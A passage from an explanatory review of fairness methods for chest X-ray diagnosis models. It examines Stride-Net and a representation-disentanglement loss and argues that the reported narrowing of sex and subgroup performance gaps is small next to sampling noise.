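$L_c$ is the disease loss and $L_{\text{GOT}}$ measures how poorly the patches match the label. $L_s$ and $L_{\text{conf}}$ are the losses of two networks that predict the patient's group. As written, the third term rewards features that reveal the group and the fourth penalises them, so the outcome depends on their relative weights.

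The results cover the No Finding label on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, for race and for race combined with sex. One measure divides the lowest sensitivity of any group by the highest, so 1 means equality. For the combined groups on MIMIC-CXR, this ratio rose from 0.377 with a standard vision transformer to 0.705 with Stride-Net, while average accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.806. But a standard ResNet-18 scored 0.685, and its accuracy was more even across groups than Stride-Net's. The article reports no uncertainty estimates and never compares all men with all women, so its results don't show whether Stride-Net narrows the gap between the sexes.

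Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, published in October, used one DenseNet with two outputs. One output holds disease features $Z_d$, and the other holds features $Z_a$ that predict age, sex and ethnicity. Within each diagnosis $c$, the team subtracted the average from both sets and penalised any remaining association between them:

$$L_{\text{decorr}}=\frac{1}{|C|\,n^2}\sum_{c\in C}\left\|\tilde Z_d^{(c)}\big(\tilde Z_a^{(c)}\big)^{\!\top}\right\|^2$$

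where $C$ is the set of diagnoses, sick and healthy, and $n$ is the number of features in each set. If sick patients with a high value on a sex feature also tend to have a high value on a disease feature, the penalty rises. A second penalty applies the same idea to the distances between patients. A third part of the loss pulls together patients who have the same diagnosis and a similar type of image but come from different groups. The method sorts each diagnosis into three such types, so that it doesn't force very different-looking cases to have the same features.

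Sun and colleagues tested their method on four tasks, using 34,809 CheXpert images divided into eight groups by sex, age and ethnicity. Compared with standard training, it reduced the equalized-odds gap from 15.4 to 10.9 percentage points and the AUROC gap from 6.0 to 5.0, while average AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.834. GroupDRO reduced the equalized-odds gap to 12.4 points. A small network could still predict sex from the disease features with 82.5% accuracy, down from 86.2%. The article gives no uncertainty intervals for the gaps.

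This study doesn't answer the question for sex either. A gap across combined groups can shrink while the sex gap grows, as in this invented example of missed disease in four groups of equal size:

| | Men under 60 | Men over 60 | Women under 60 | Women over 60 | Largest gap between groups | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 20% | 12% | 18% | 10 points | 0 |
| After | 11% | 14% | 15% | 18% | 7 points | −4 points |

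The method looks fairer because it helped older men. But the classifier now misses more disease in women than in men, and no group of women is better off than before.

### How the improvements compare with noise

The changes in the sex gap are small compared with the chance variation in measuring it. In the image-editing study, the test set is a tenth of the NIH patients, with about 11,000 images. A disease that appears in 4% of those images would have about 250 positive images from men and 200 from women, so its sex gap in AUROC would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. Even with no true gap, chance would produce an absolute gap of about 0.02 on average, so much of the 0.031 measured before editing may be noise.

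The change in the gap is less noisy than the gap itself, and a median over 15 labels is steadier than a single result. But even a margin of ±0.01 would be twice the reported improvement of 0.005. Solomon and colleagues also trained the transformer version from only one random starting point. In Zong and colleagues' benchmark, keeping a different version of the same standard model, with no fairness method, changed the sex gap on MIMIC-CXR by 0.010.

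The 44.6% reduction on the NIH images is harder to judge without the absolute gaps. A gap that started at 0.02 would have shrunk by 0.009, and one that started at 0.05 by 0.022. If each of the five diseases appeared in 5% of the test images, the margin of error from sampling patients would be about ±0.016 for the average gap, or perhaps ±0.01 for a change measured on the same images. Only the 0.022 reduction would be clearly larger than the sampling error.

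Combined groups make the problem worse. If eight equally large groups had the same true performance, the gap between the best and worst measured results would still average 2.8 times the standard error of one group's result, compared with 1.1 times for two groups. A perfectly fair model would therefore still show part of the gap that Sun and colleagues measured.

Ibrahim and colleagues make the same complaint about audits of small subgroups, where the confidence interval is often wider than the bias. They propose also testing on generated images. In their CT experiment, a large generated test set ranked ten groups defined by sex and age in the same order as a large real one. But for well-represented groups, a small real test set gave more accurate estimates. Men and women are both well represented in the public X-ray collections, so for the sex gap it would be simpler to retrain each model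 several times, score all the versions on the same real patients and publish an interval for the change.
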